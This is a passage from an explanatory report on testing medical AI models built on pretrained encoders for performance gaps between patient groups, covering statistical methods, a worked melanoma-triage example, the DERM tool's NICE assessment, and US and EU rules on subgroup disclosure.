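Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether changes to pretraining would remove the gap. They pretrained 22 encoders on chest X-rays, some with equal numbers of images from each racial category and some with reports from which they had deleted demographic words. They also used an untrained encoder with random parameters. None of the 299 additional models built on these encoders had a significant racial gap in AUROC at either hospital, but 259 had a significant gap in FPR in Boston and 140 had one at Stanford.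 Averaged over the two hospitals, the median FPR gap was 0.096 with racially balanced pretraining, 0.092 with edited reports and 0.093 with the untrained encoder, compared with 0.092 for the public encoders. An untrained encoder still passes on some information about an image, such as its brightness, which the head can use to give one group higher scores. The gap can therefore arise without any pretraining data, so an audit of those data cannot rule it out.

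The pretraining method made some difference. On the combined patients of both hospitals, encoders pretrained on X-rays together with their reports were more accurate than the others. The racial gap in FPR differed significantly between the two kinds of encoder in 54 comparisons, and it was smaller for the encoders trained with reports in 51 of them. Developers have good reason to prefer these encoders, but 125 of the 130 models built on them still had a significant racial gap in FPR within hospitals.

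## How is a downstream model tested group by group?

A clinic tests a downstream model by running the finished system on its own patients, with the threshold already fixed, and checking whether the results differ between groups by more than chance would explain. The calculations are simple, but finding enough patients is much harder. The clinic also has to choose which kind of equality it wants, because it usually can't have every kind at once.

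A hypothetical clinic sees 4,000 patients a year with a suspicious mole, 5% of whom have melanoma. It has trained a head on a frozen skin encoder and wants to use the model to decide who sees a dermatologist within two weeks and who joins the ordinary waiting list. A real comparison is DERM, an AI tool that hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use to sort urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer. NICE, the public body that evaluates medical technologies for the NHS, has published its committee's discussion of the evidence on DERM.

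### Fixing the use and the groups

The clinic starts by writing down what the model will decide and what harm each kind of error could do. A patient with a missed melanoma may wait for months while the cancer spreads. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and perhaps a biopsy. These harms determine the threshold, and they depend on the stage of care at which the clinic uses the model. NICE's committee considered DERM only for patients whom a doctor had already referred urgently, about 6% of whom turn out to have skin cancer. Results from those patients would not carry over to a pharmacy that offered the same tool to anyone worried about a mole.

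Next, the clinic lists the groups it will compare. Skin tone, age and sex are obvious choices. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who describe *meval*, a free statistical toolbox for this kind of test, also recommend including technical details such as the recording device. The clinic has to make the list before seeing the results, because an analyst who picks out the worst-looking group and tests only that one will often mistake a chance difference for a real gap.

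Combinations of attributes need testing too, since a model can do well for women and for older people but badly for older women. But the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands and three ranges of skin tone make 9 single groups, 26 pairs and 24 triples, for a total of 59. If the model worked equally well for everyone and the 59 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the usual 5% level would be about 95%. The standard remedy is to use a stricter level for each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.085%. This makes real gaps harder to detect, so the clinic has good reason to test fewer groups.

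Comparing each group with the remaining patients, instead of with every other group, also requires fewer tests. Researchers define "the remaining patients" differently. Sutariya and Petersen would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 and over, which leaves out older women and younger men. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it, which is closer to what a clinic wants to know.

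### Collecting patients and diagnoses

A biopsy gives a reliable diagnosis, but doctors don't biopsy most moles that look harmless. One study of DERM treated a single dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis for every lesion without a biopsy, and NICE's committee was concerned that this could bias the results.

Leaving the unbiopsied lesions out of the test would be worse, because it could inflate the model's sensitivity. Suppose one group has 100 melanomas, of which doctors biopsy 80 and overlook 20 that look harmless. If the model flags 76 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20, its sensitivity is 95% on the biopsied melanomas but 80% on all 100. DERM's manufacturer told NICE that clinicians are less accurate at assessing skin lesions in Black and Asian patients. If so, testing only on biopsied moles could overestimate sensitivity most for these patients. The clinic can reduce the problem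 by having several dermatologists review the photographs and by checking a year later whether any patient who wasn't biopsied has developed melanoma.

Unrecorded outcomes are a related problem. DERM's manufacturer had data on 85,955 lesions from NHS services, but only 27,747 had both a final outcome and an assessment by a recent version of the software. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a patient's chance of entering the data depends on both the diagnosis and the patient's group, even the best possible model for each group in those data can give misleading risks for real patients. The clinic can't detect this error from the data alone, so it needs to know how patients dropped out.

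### Freezing the model

Before the test, the clinic settles everything that affects a decision: the encoder version, the head, the image processing, the threshold and the rule for rejecting blurred photographs. It must choose the threshold using data from other patients, because a threshold chosen on the test patients will suit them better than it suits anyone else. It should also keep all photographs of one patient in the same set, either training or test.

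Public test images can be a problem because the base model may have been pretrained on them. Lotfinia and colleagues found that 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images were on the published list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO. Their main results held without RAD-DINO, but a developer could not have assumed they would. Testing on the clinic's own recent photographs avoids this problem.

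### Results for each group

After a year, the clinic has these results. For simplicity, melanoma is equally common in all three groups, although in reality it is much rarer in people with dark skin.

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Melanomas flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Benign moles flagged | FPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 90 of 100 | 90% (83–94%) | 380 of 1,900 | 20% (18–22%) |
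| III–IV | 70 of 80 | 88% (78–93%) | 320 of 1,520 | 21% (19–23%) |
| V–VI | 15 of 20 | 75% (53–89%) | 99 of 380 | 26% (22–31%) |

The clinic calculates the intervals with Wilson's method, which Sutariya and Petersen use for sensitivity and similar rates. It also calculates AUROC and calibration for each group. If the darkest-skinned patients had more false alarms but fewer missed melanomas, the threshold would be the likely cause. Here they seem to have more of both errors, and changing the threshold could not reduce both at once.

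Some popular measures, such as accuracy, are unsuitable for comparing groups. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it depends on how common the disease is. A model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate in a group where 5% have melanoma and 99% accurate in a group where 1% do. Sutariya and Petersen tested a skin cancer model and found that accuracy differed significantly between groups but AUROC did not. They attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to how common cancer was in each group.

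Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, also changes with sample size, so two equally well-calibrated groups can have different values if one is smaller. The toolbox includes a corrected measure, but even that needs plenty of patients. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with 100 simulated samples of 100 patients each. The calibration curves varied widely between samples, even though the underlying model was perfectly calibrated.

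### How many patients are enough?

The approximate 95% interval for a sensitivity of 80% is

±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

where n is the number of patients in the group who have melanoma. If 5% of patients have melanoma and the group makes up 10% of patients, only one patient in 200 counts towards n:

| Melanomas in the group | 95% interval | Patients needed in total | Years at this clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
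| 25 | ±16 points | 5,000 | 1¼ |
| 100 | ±8 points | 20,000 | 5 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 80,000 | 20 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients. Detecting a gap is even harder, because the other patients' sensitivity is also uncertain. Suppose the true sensitivity is 70% in this group and 80% in everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the clinic would need about 180 melanomas in the group, or 36,000 patients in total. The FPR is much easier to measure, because most moles are benign. The smallest group has 380 benign moles in one year, which is enough to measure an FPR of 20% to within about 4 percentage points.

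Published guidance gives similar numbers. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that simulating the particular model and population is more reliable than any such rule of thumb. These recommendations are for testing the model as a whole, so a clinic that wants a conclusion about each group needs a comparable number of patients with the outcome in each one.

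Most datasets have too few patients per group to reliably detect a gap in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models by group, estimates that the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 is 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. None of the 78 groups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median group had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that 75% of groups defined by one attribute were large enough to test adequately, compared with 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three.

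A very small group may never produce a clear result. Suppose a model misses 20% of melanomas overall, and one group has only one melanoma. If the model misses it, the group's sensitivity is 0%, but there was a 20% chance of that even if the model works equally well for everyone. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for a group of a given size, how extreme the model's decisions must be before a test can flag the group as disadvantaged.

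### The gap that chance produces

The clinic's best and worst groups differ in sensitivity by 15 points. Even a perfectly fair model would almost always show some gap, because measured sensitivity varies by chance from group to group. If the true sensitivity were 87.5% in all three groups, samples of this size would still produce an average gap of 8 or 9 points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that random variation makes most common summaries of group differences too high on average, and that the error is largest when some groups are small. Ordinary bootstrapping does not solve the problem, because each redrawn sample adds more random variation and the resulting interval can easily miss the true gap. On a public income dataset, standard methods found significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after the researchers corrected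 for chance.

Lotfinia and colleagues use resampling differently, to find out how large a gap chance alone would produce. They measure each group's value m in the full test set and define the gap as the highest value minus the lowest. They then draw patients at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test set, and calculate a new value m* for each group. The chance gap in that draw is

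chance gap = highest (m* − m) − lowest (m* − m)

Subtracting m removes the difference that the researchers originally observed and leaves only the random movement. In one draw, the clinic's three sensitivities might change from 0.90, 0.875 and 0.75 to 0.88, 0.90 and 0.80. The changes are −0.02, +0.025 and +0.05, so the chance gap is 0.07. After 1,000 draws, the P value is

P = (1 + number of draws with a chance gap at least as large as the real gap) / (1 + number of usable draws)

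If 110 of the 1,000 draws had a chance gap of 0.15 or more, P would be 111/1,001, or about 0.11, and the clinic could not rule out chance as the cause of its sensitivity gap. Its 6-point gap in FPR is much harder to explain by chance, which would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred tests.

Each draw has to include or leave out all of a patient's images together. A model that misreads one photograph of a mole will probably misread other photographs of the same mole, so they are not independent tests. Lotfinia and colleagues' Boston test set had 44,636 X-rays from 11,179 patients, about four each. When they resampled patients instead of treating every image as independent, the typical gap expected by chance was 1.18 times as large for AUROC, 1.44 times for sensitivity and 2.10 times for FPR.

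They then shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap between groups was due to chance. A sound test should report a significant gap about 5% of the time:

| Measure | False findings, resampling patients | False findings, counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| FPR | 5% | 52% |

A developer who counted images instead of patients would therefore find a racial gap in the false positive rate about half the time, even if none existed. Keeping only one image per patient also avoids this error but loses data.

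### Is it skin tone or the camera?

A gap that is too large for chance may still have a cause other than the attribute that defines the groups. Suppose 70% of the clinic's patients with the darkest skin attend a branch with an old camera, compared with 10% of those with the lightest skin and 20% of those in between. The FPR is 29% with the old camera and 19% with the new one, whatever the patient's skin tone. For the darkest skin, this gives

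0.7 × 29% + 0.3 × 19% = 26%

The same calculation gives 20% and 21% for the other two groups, so the camera explains the whole gap in FPR.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a general version of this check. The evaluator reweights all the patients until they match one group on the suspected cause, then compares their results with that group's. Here, the evaluator would give more weight to patients from the branch until 70% of the total had used the old camera. This would raise the overall FPR from 21% to 26%, the same as the FPR for patients with the darkest skin. The evaluator could instead compare groups separately within each camera, age band or hospital, but each comparison would include fewer patients.

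Age differences often explain performance gaps between other groups. Lotfinia and colleagues found that AUROC differed significantly between patients with different types of health insurance in 59 of 117 X-ray models. But people aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and about 30% of the rest. When the researchers compared patients within the same age band, none of the AUROC gaps was significant, although the smaller groups also made the test less sensitive.

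Even after the cause is found, the clinic's darker-skinned patients still have more unnecessary appointments, and the branch needs a new camera to fix this. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the reweighted comparison can also make a poor model look acceptable. If a model is bad at assessing older patients because it trained on too few of them, the comparison will attribute the gap to age for any group with many older members, even though a better model could reduce it.

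### Which kind of equality?

The clinic might want a flag to mean the same risk in every group and also want equal error rates. If melanoma is more common in one group, it generally cannot have both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from an equation that holds for any test:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

Here, p is the share of the group that has the disease and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have it. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different values of p, their FPRs must differ. In this example, 10% of group A and 5% of group B have melanoma:

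| | Sensitivity | PPV | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV, group A | 80% | 25% | 27% |
| Equal PPV, group B | 80% | 25% | 13% |
| Equal error rates, group A | 80% | 31% | 20% |
| Equal error rates, group B | 80% | 17% | 20% |

In the first two rows, flagged patients in both groups have a one-in-four chance of melanoma, but healthy patients in group A are twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in group B. In the last two rows, healthy patients in both groups have the same chance of a false alarm, but a flagged patient in group B is much less likely to have melanoma than one in group A.

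Changing the threshold does not get rid of the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove for the scores themselves. If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals p. Let x be the average score of its ill patients and y the average score of its healthy ones. Then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and so p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

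If x and y are the same in two groups, this can hold for both only if the disease is equally common in them (p is the same) or every prediction is correct (x is 1 and y is 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that requiring the conditions to hold only approximately helps little, because the disease must then be nearly equally common in both groups or the predictions nearly perfect.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than White defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both sides were right because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for White defendants. The difference is much greater for melanoma. NICE's committee heard that melanoma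 and squamous cell carcinoma, another dangerous skin cancer, are 20 to 30 times more likely in White ethnic groups than in others, although the difference may be smaller among referred patients.

Pfohl and colleagues go further and work out which measures should match if a model predicts as well as possible. They assume that the data represent the patients accurately and that the model doesn't know which group a patient belongs to:

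| How the groups differ | Calibration in each group | Sensitivity and FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors are more common in one group but mean the same risk | Good | Usually unequal |
| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same | Usually poor in some groups | Equal |
| The disease is equally common but looks different | Usually poor in some groups | Usually unequal |

If an ideal model can use group membership, only its calibration is sure to match across groups, so an evaluator who expects every measure to match will find fault even with the best possible model. It is also a mistake to excuse every gap as a natural difference between groups, because the table describes an ideal model, and a head trained on images of a few hundred moles may be far from ideal. Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on simulated data and US census records, not on medical images.

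For melanoma referral, the clinic could reasonably put sensitivity first, because a missed cancer does much more harm than an extra appointment. It would then check that patients with scores near the threshold have a similar risk of melanoma in every group, and accept some difference in false positive rates between groups.

### Should the model do better for those worse off?

Equal performance may not be enough for a group that already has worse health. Google's HEAL framework tests whether a model performs best for the groups with the worst health outcomes. *HEAL* (Schaekermann and Horn, 2024) describes four steps. The evaluator chooses the groups and a performance measure, measures existing health differences between the groups, measures the model's performance in each group, and estimates the probability that the model performs better where health is worse.

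Google tried this on a model that ranks 288 skin conditions, using 5,420 cases from the United States and Australia. The health data came from public databases and included the years of life each group loses to skin disease. The estimated likelihood that the model performed equitably was 80.5% across race and ethnicity and 92.1% across the sexes. The model did less well across age groups. People aged 70 and over have the worst outcomes from non-cancer skin conditions, but the model did not perform best for them.

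These percentages measure confidence about the order of the groups, not the size of any gap between them, so a model could score highly while performing only slightly better for the group with worse health.

A developer could also raise the HEAL score by making the model worse for healthier patients. In Schaekermann and Horn's example, group A has worse health than group B. Two models are both right 75% of the time for A, but the first is right 70% of the time for B and the second 80%. The first has the better HEAL score, although it is worse for B and no better for A. Schaekermann and Horn therefore require that no change to a model make performance worse for any group. They also acknowledge that HEAL does not measure whether a model reduces differences in health, since that depends on the care patients get before and after the model is used.

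Under HEAL, the invented clinic would have a reason to require the model to perform better on dark skin than on light skin. According to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*, people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to die of skin cancer than White people, even when doctors find it at the same stage.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gap matters. In this clinic, a gap of 15 percentage points isn't significant, even though it would mean three more missed melanomas a year among 20 patients. In a large enough study, a gap of half a point would be significant. So the clinic should set its limits before it sees any results. For example, it might require that sensitivity in every group be at least 85% and no more than 5 points below the sensitivity for all other patients.

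It then compares the whole interval with the limit. For skin types V and VI, the interval runs from 53% to 89%, so the true sensitivity could be well below 85% or somewhat above it. The model hasn't passed or failed for these patients, and the clinic needs more data before it relies on the model for them.

Reports often treat a finding of no clear difference as a pass. In one study, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% (95% interval 84.7% to 98.1%), compared with 97.0% (88.7% to 99.5%) for dermatologists who assessed photographs. NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, because the intervals overlapped. It also noted that the study had not tested whether the two were equivalent, which would have required a limit on the acceptable difference. The overlap is weak reassurance because DERM's true sensitivity could be as low as 85%.

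The clinic's report should give readers enough detail to judge the model for themselves. For rare findings in X-rays, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) recommends reporting the number of cases, the missed cases in each group, the uncertainty, the extra workload and the rule for setting the threshold. The same list would suit a melanoma model.

### When group data are missing or too few

Some clinics don't record the patient characteristics they need to test a model group by group. For a skin model, the most useful characteristic is skin tone, which staff can measure when they take the photograph. Experts advised NICE that studies should use a spectrophotometer, which measures the melanin in the skin, because it is more accurate than the Fitzpatrick scale.

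If ethnicity is missing, analysts sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in one group and 70% in another, with equal numbers of melanomas in each, and the method assigns one patient in five to the wrong group at random. The measured sensitivities would be 86% and 74%, so the 20-point gap would look like 12 points. If the errors are not random, the distortion can be harder to predict. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) provides a way to calculate how large the distortion could be.

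Other groups are recorded but have too few cases to test reliably. Stakeholders told NICE that Black and Asian patients account for fewer than 1 in 200 of the UK's skin cancer diagnoses, so a study that needed 100 cancers from these patients would have to include more than 20,000 skin cancers in total. Since 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, the study would need over 330,000 patients, nearly half of the UK's urgent skin cancer referrals in a year. In the available data, DERM missed no cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE's committee stressed how few data there are. If there were only ten such cancers, for instance, DERM could find all ten even if its true sensitivity were about 70%.

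Several clinics can pool their patients, provided they also report results for each site, because a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between groups. Researchers can also seek out more patients from small groups. Sutariya and Petersen built an X-ray test set with up to 35 positive images for each finding in each of five racial groups. Such a test set works for measuring sensitivity, which depends only on patients who have the disease, but predicted risks will look wrong unless the analyst corrects for the artificial mix of patients. Public images can help with some tasks. *3 ways we are building equity into our health work* (Horn, 2024) describes the SCIN collection, which has more than 10,000 skin images labeled for skin tone. But SCIN concentrates on common problems such as rashes and infections, so it would add little to a melanoma test.

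If the numbers remain too small, the clinic can limit the decisions it leaves to the model. Under NICE's recommendations, hospitals may use DERM for three years while the manufacturer collects more evidence, but a health professional must review the results for people with black or brown skin. NICE kept these recommendations when it updated the guidance in March 2026. The review takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save. At two NHS hospital trusts, reviewers overruled DERM in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked as safe to discharge from the urgent pathway.

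### Repair, retest and monitor

The right repair depends on what caused the gap. The invented clinic would replace the old camera to reduce false alarms. If more data confirmed the low sensitivity for dark skin, it would add melanomas on dark skin to the training set or try another encoder. It would then have to repeat the test for every group, since a repair that helps one group can harm another. The new test needs new patients, because if the clinic tried five repairs on the same 20 melanomas and kept the one with the smallest gap, that gap might be small only by chance.

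The model needs another test after any change to the encoder, head, threshold or camera. A change in the patients can matter just as much, so the clinic keeps monitoring the model after it passes. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises sites to consider having a clinician check every result when they first introduce DERM. These checks would also produce local data on DERM's errors.

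Monitoring can reveal some problems much sooner than others. The clinic can track the share of patients flagged in each group every month without waiting for a diagnosis, and a sudden rise or fall after a software update would be a reason to investigate. The clinic can estimate the FPR in its smallest group once a year. Detecting a fall in sensitivity in that group could take several years, because it has only about 20 melanomas a year. A fall from 90% to 80% would mean two more missed cancers a year, which would be hard to distinguish from chance without more data.

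## Who must do the evaluation, and what do the rules require?

The developer of the downstream model has to do the main evaluation, because nobody else has the encoder, head and threshold together before the product goes on sale. The hospital then has to check that the results hold for its own patients. US regulators also hold the maker of the finished product responsible, but they only recommend testing by patient group and don't require it. The federal government is also repealing its clearest requirement to disclose fairness results.

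### Who can change what

| | Can change | Needs to tell the others |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model supplier | Pretraining data and encoder | Which patients the pretraining covered, known weaknesses, any new version |
| Downstream developer | Choice of encoder, head, labels, default threshold | Results and number of cases for each group, encoder version |
| Hospital | Equipment, which patients the model assesses, sometimes the threshold | Errors found locally, changes in patients or equipment |
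| Regulator | Conditions for sale | The evidence behind its decision |

Suppose a hospital finds that a skin model misses melanomas on dark skin. The developer can retrain the head on more images of these cancers, but if the encoder represents them poorly, only the supplier can correct the pretraining. The hospital's finding therefore has to reach the supplier. Kiraly and colleagues call incorporating users' data and feedback into Google's base models a "challenging goal", so developers can't yet rely on this happening.

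A hospital that trains its own head on a free encoder is also the developer, so it takes on the developer's share of the testing. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Rules limited to academic centres would leave out a community hospital that builds and uses its own model with fewer experts.

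### What Google's terms leave to the developer

Google supplies its health models "as is". Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), the developer alone is responsible for deciding whether a model suits a given use. Anyone who distributes a model built on Google's must seek approval from health regulators where the law requires it. If a developer's use of the models injures a patient, the developer must cover Google's resulting legal costs and liabilities. Developers may not use the models in any way that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device.

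These terms are partly reasonable, since a developer who must pay for injuries has a motive to test. But they don't require testing, by patient group or otherwise. Google recommends such testing in its model cards, which are not part of the contract. For another set of pretrained models, Google's *Medical AI Foundations Checkpoints* explicitly makes it the user's "sole responsibility to build and test the final machine learning system".

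Under the terms, a developer who distributes a modified model must include the agreement, Google's restrictions on use and a notice of the changes, but does not have to include the model card or any test results. A hospital could therefore receive the model without learning which patients it was tested on.

Google reserves the right to update the models. Developers who keep their own copy of the encoder decide when to change it and can retest first, but those who rely on a copy hosted by the supplier need a contract that guarantees notice of any change.

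### The FDA and the finished device

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A base model may not be a device in itself, as the FDA has noted, but a product that uses one to detect melanoma could be.

FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, uses "model" for the mathematical part alone and "AI-enabled device" for the whole product. To address bias, it recommends collecting evidence on whether the device benefits patients of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly. According to a summary by the law firm Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft's performance measures include sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, along with subgroup analysis.

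So the FDA is asking the right company for the right results on the right model, but it isn't requiring them. In the draft, "should" means recommended, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has said that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients, according to MedTech Dive.

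A hospital can't assume that a cleared device has met a fairness standard. The FDA can clear an AI device if it is substantially equivalent to an existing device with the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The existing device doesn't have to use AI, and it would be a poor benchmark for fairness if it lacked good subgroup results.

In August 2026, the agency addressed base models more directly in a discussion paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers products that generate content such as text, not a simple head that outputs a risk score, but its reasoning also fits such models. It describes an approach in which evaluators would test the final product as configured for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for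 regulating GenAI devices*. A consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists ten elements that such a test could cover, including performance in subgroups such as people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy.

None of this is policy yet. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and lawyers at Covington say formal guidance could take months or years (Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

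### Confidential files on base models

The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their base models, including training data, known failures and subgroup performance. With the supplier's permission, a device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application. The file would not clear the base model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026).

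The files could help FDA reviewers trace a gap to thin pretraining coverage. They would help developers and hospitals less, because suppliers could withhold the contents from both, leaving a developer unable to use the files to choose between two encoders. Suppliers may also decide not to file, and the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

A new encoder version can also change a product's results without any decision by the manufacturer. The FDA lets manufacturers describe some changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If a device went through the FDA's full approval process and remains safe and effective, changes that follow the plan need no further application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. But a manufacturer can hardly include a change in its plan if the encoder's supplier has not announced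 it.

### What manufacturers disclose

Public records suggest that voluntary disclosure has been poor. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved. The records for only 17 mentioned considering performance in demographic subgroups. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues examined the public documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

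These figures show that a hospital usually couldn't find subgroup results by looking up a device. Manufacturers may have given the FDA results that the public documents leave out, so we can't tell from the figures how many companies did the tests. Both reviews predate the January 2025 draft, and the public documents for newer devices may include subgroup results more often.

### A disclosure rule on its way out

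Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as a sepsis alert. These include the tool's intended patients, its training data and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of hospitals and technology companies, designed a template to match the rule. The template's instructions (CHAI, 2024) list fairness results on data from the same source as the training data and on outside data.

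The law firm Mintz explains in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rule was meant to help users judge for themselves whether a tool is fair and valid. It applied only to companies that chose to include predictive tools in certified software, so it did not cover a hospital that trained its own head outside that software.

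The federal office for health information technology (ONC) finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the office settled on removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34, but kept its plan to drop the AI disclosures. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October. A few provisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

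The office proposed the repeal partly because the disclosures had no demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That is weak evidence against them, since they had been compulsory for less than a year when the office made the proposal in December 2025. They also help mostly before a purchase, when any benefit to patients is hard to measure. California's attorney general compared them to a nutrition label in a February 2026 letter about the proposal (California Attorney General, 2026).

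Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital chain may well get them, but a small clinic has less power to insist.

### The duty not to discriminate

The federal non-discrimination rule that complicates race-based thresholds, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding. They must look for tools that use race, sex or age as inputs and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not require anyone to calculate results by group.

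The rule's wording fits older risk calculators better than models built on encoders. A kidney formula with a term for race is easy to identify, but a head that receives only an embedding has no separate input for race. A hospital might therefore conclude it need not look for a problem, even though networks can recognise race in the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but the hospital would find unequal errors only by measuring them.

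### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further. It classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must check their training and test data for bias. Their technical documentation must include accuracy for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, and their instructions to hospitals must include performance by group "when appropriate".

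These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act, adopted in 2024, set their start date as 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as 2 August 2028.

Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose AI models have had a separate duty to tell companies that build on these models what the models can and can't do. Many medical encoders probably aren't covered by this duty. The Commission's guidelines use two rough criteria for a general-purpose model: a large amount of training computation and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. An encoder that only produces embeddings does not meet the second.

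Another part of the Act, which could apply to medical encoders, requires manufacturers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers to agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide. Components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but lawyers could dispute whether Google's terms qualify, because those terms restrict use. Even if the duty applies, it doesn't require the supplier to test every downstream model by group.

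### Voluntary standards

Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key social and demographic groups. It is useful when a developer publishes a study, but many products never appear in one.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the 29 STANDING Together recommendations on health data. More than 350 representatives from 58 countries contributed to them, and 194 people from 25 countries voted on the draft items. Some of the recommendations tell dataset curators how to document who is in a dataset and what its limits are. The others help data users find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities. Alderman and colleagues advise treating missing information about a dataset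 as a limitation in itself. On that view, a supplier who cannot say how many women were in the pretraining data should report this as a weakness of the encoder.

CHAI's model card comes closest to describing a downstream model, because its November 2024 draft is explicitly for an AI system applied to a particular health use rather than a general foundation model. On the card, developers name the base model and its version, describe fairness across patient groups, and explain what they did and didn't consider. They also state whether the test patients came from the same population as the training data, a different population or the hospital itself. CHAI recommends a new card whenever the base model changes and advises users to request an updated one every year.

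The draft lets the developer choose the fairness measure, so a developer could report equal AUROCs and leave out unequal error rates at the threshold. A buyer should therefore also ask for sensitivity and FPR by group, with the number of cases behind each figure. In February 2025, CHAI announced a public registry for completed cards, according to its *Applied Model Card*. Developers will have one less reason to fill in the cards when the federal disclosure rule ends.

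| Rule or standard | Subgroup results? | On which model? | From whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Recommended | Finished device | Manufacturer |
| Federal health-record rule | Required until the repeal takes effect | Predictive tool in certified software | Software company |
| Federal non-discrimination rule | Not required | Tool in use | Hospital |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required once the duties apply | Finished system | Manufacturer |
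| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not specifically required | Base model | Supplier |
| TRIPOD+AI | Recommended | Model in the study | Researchers |
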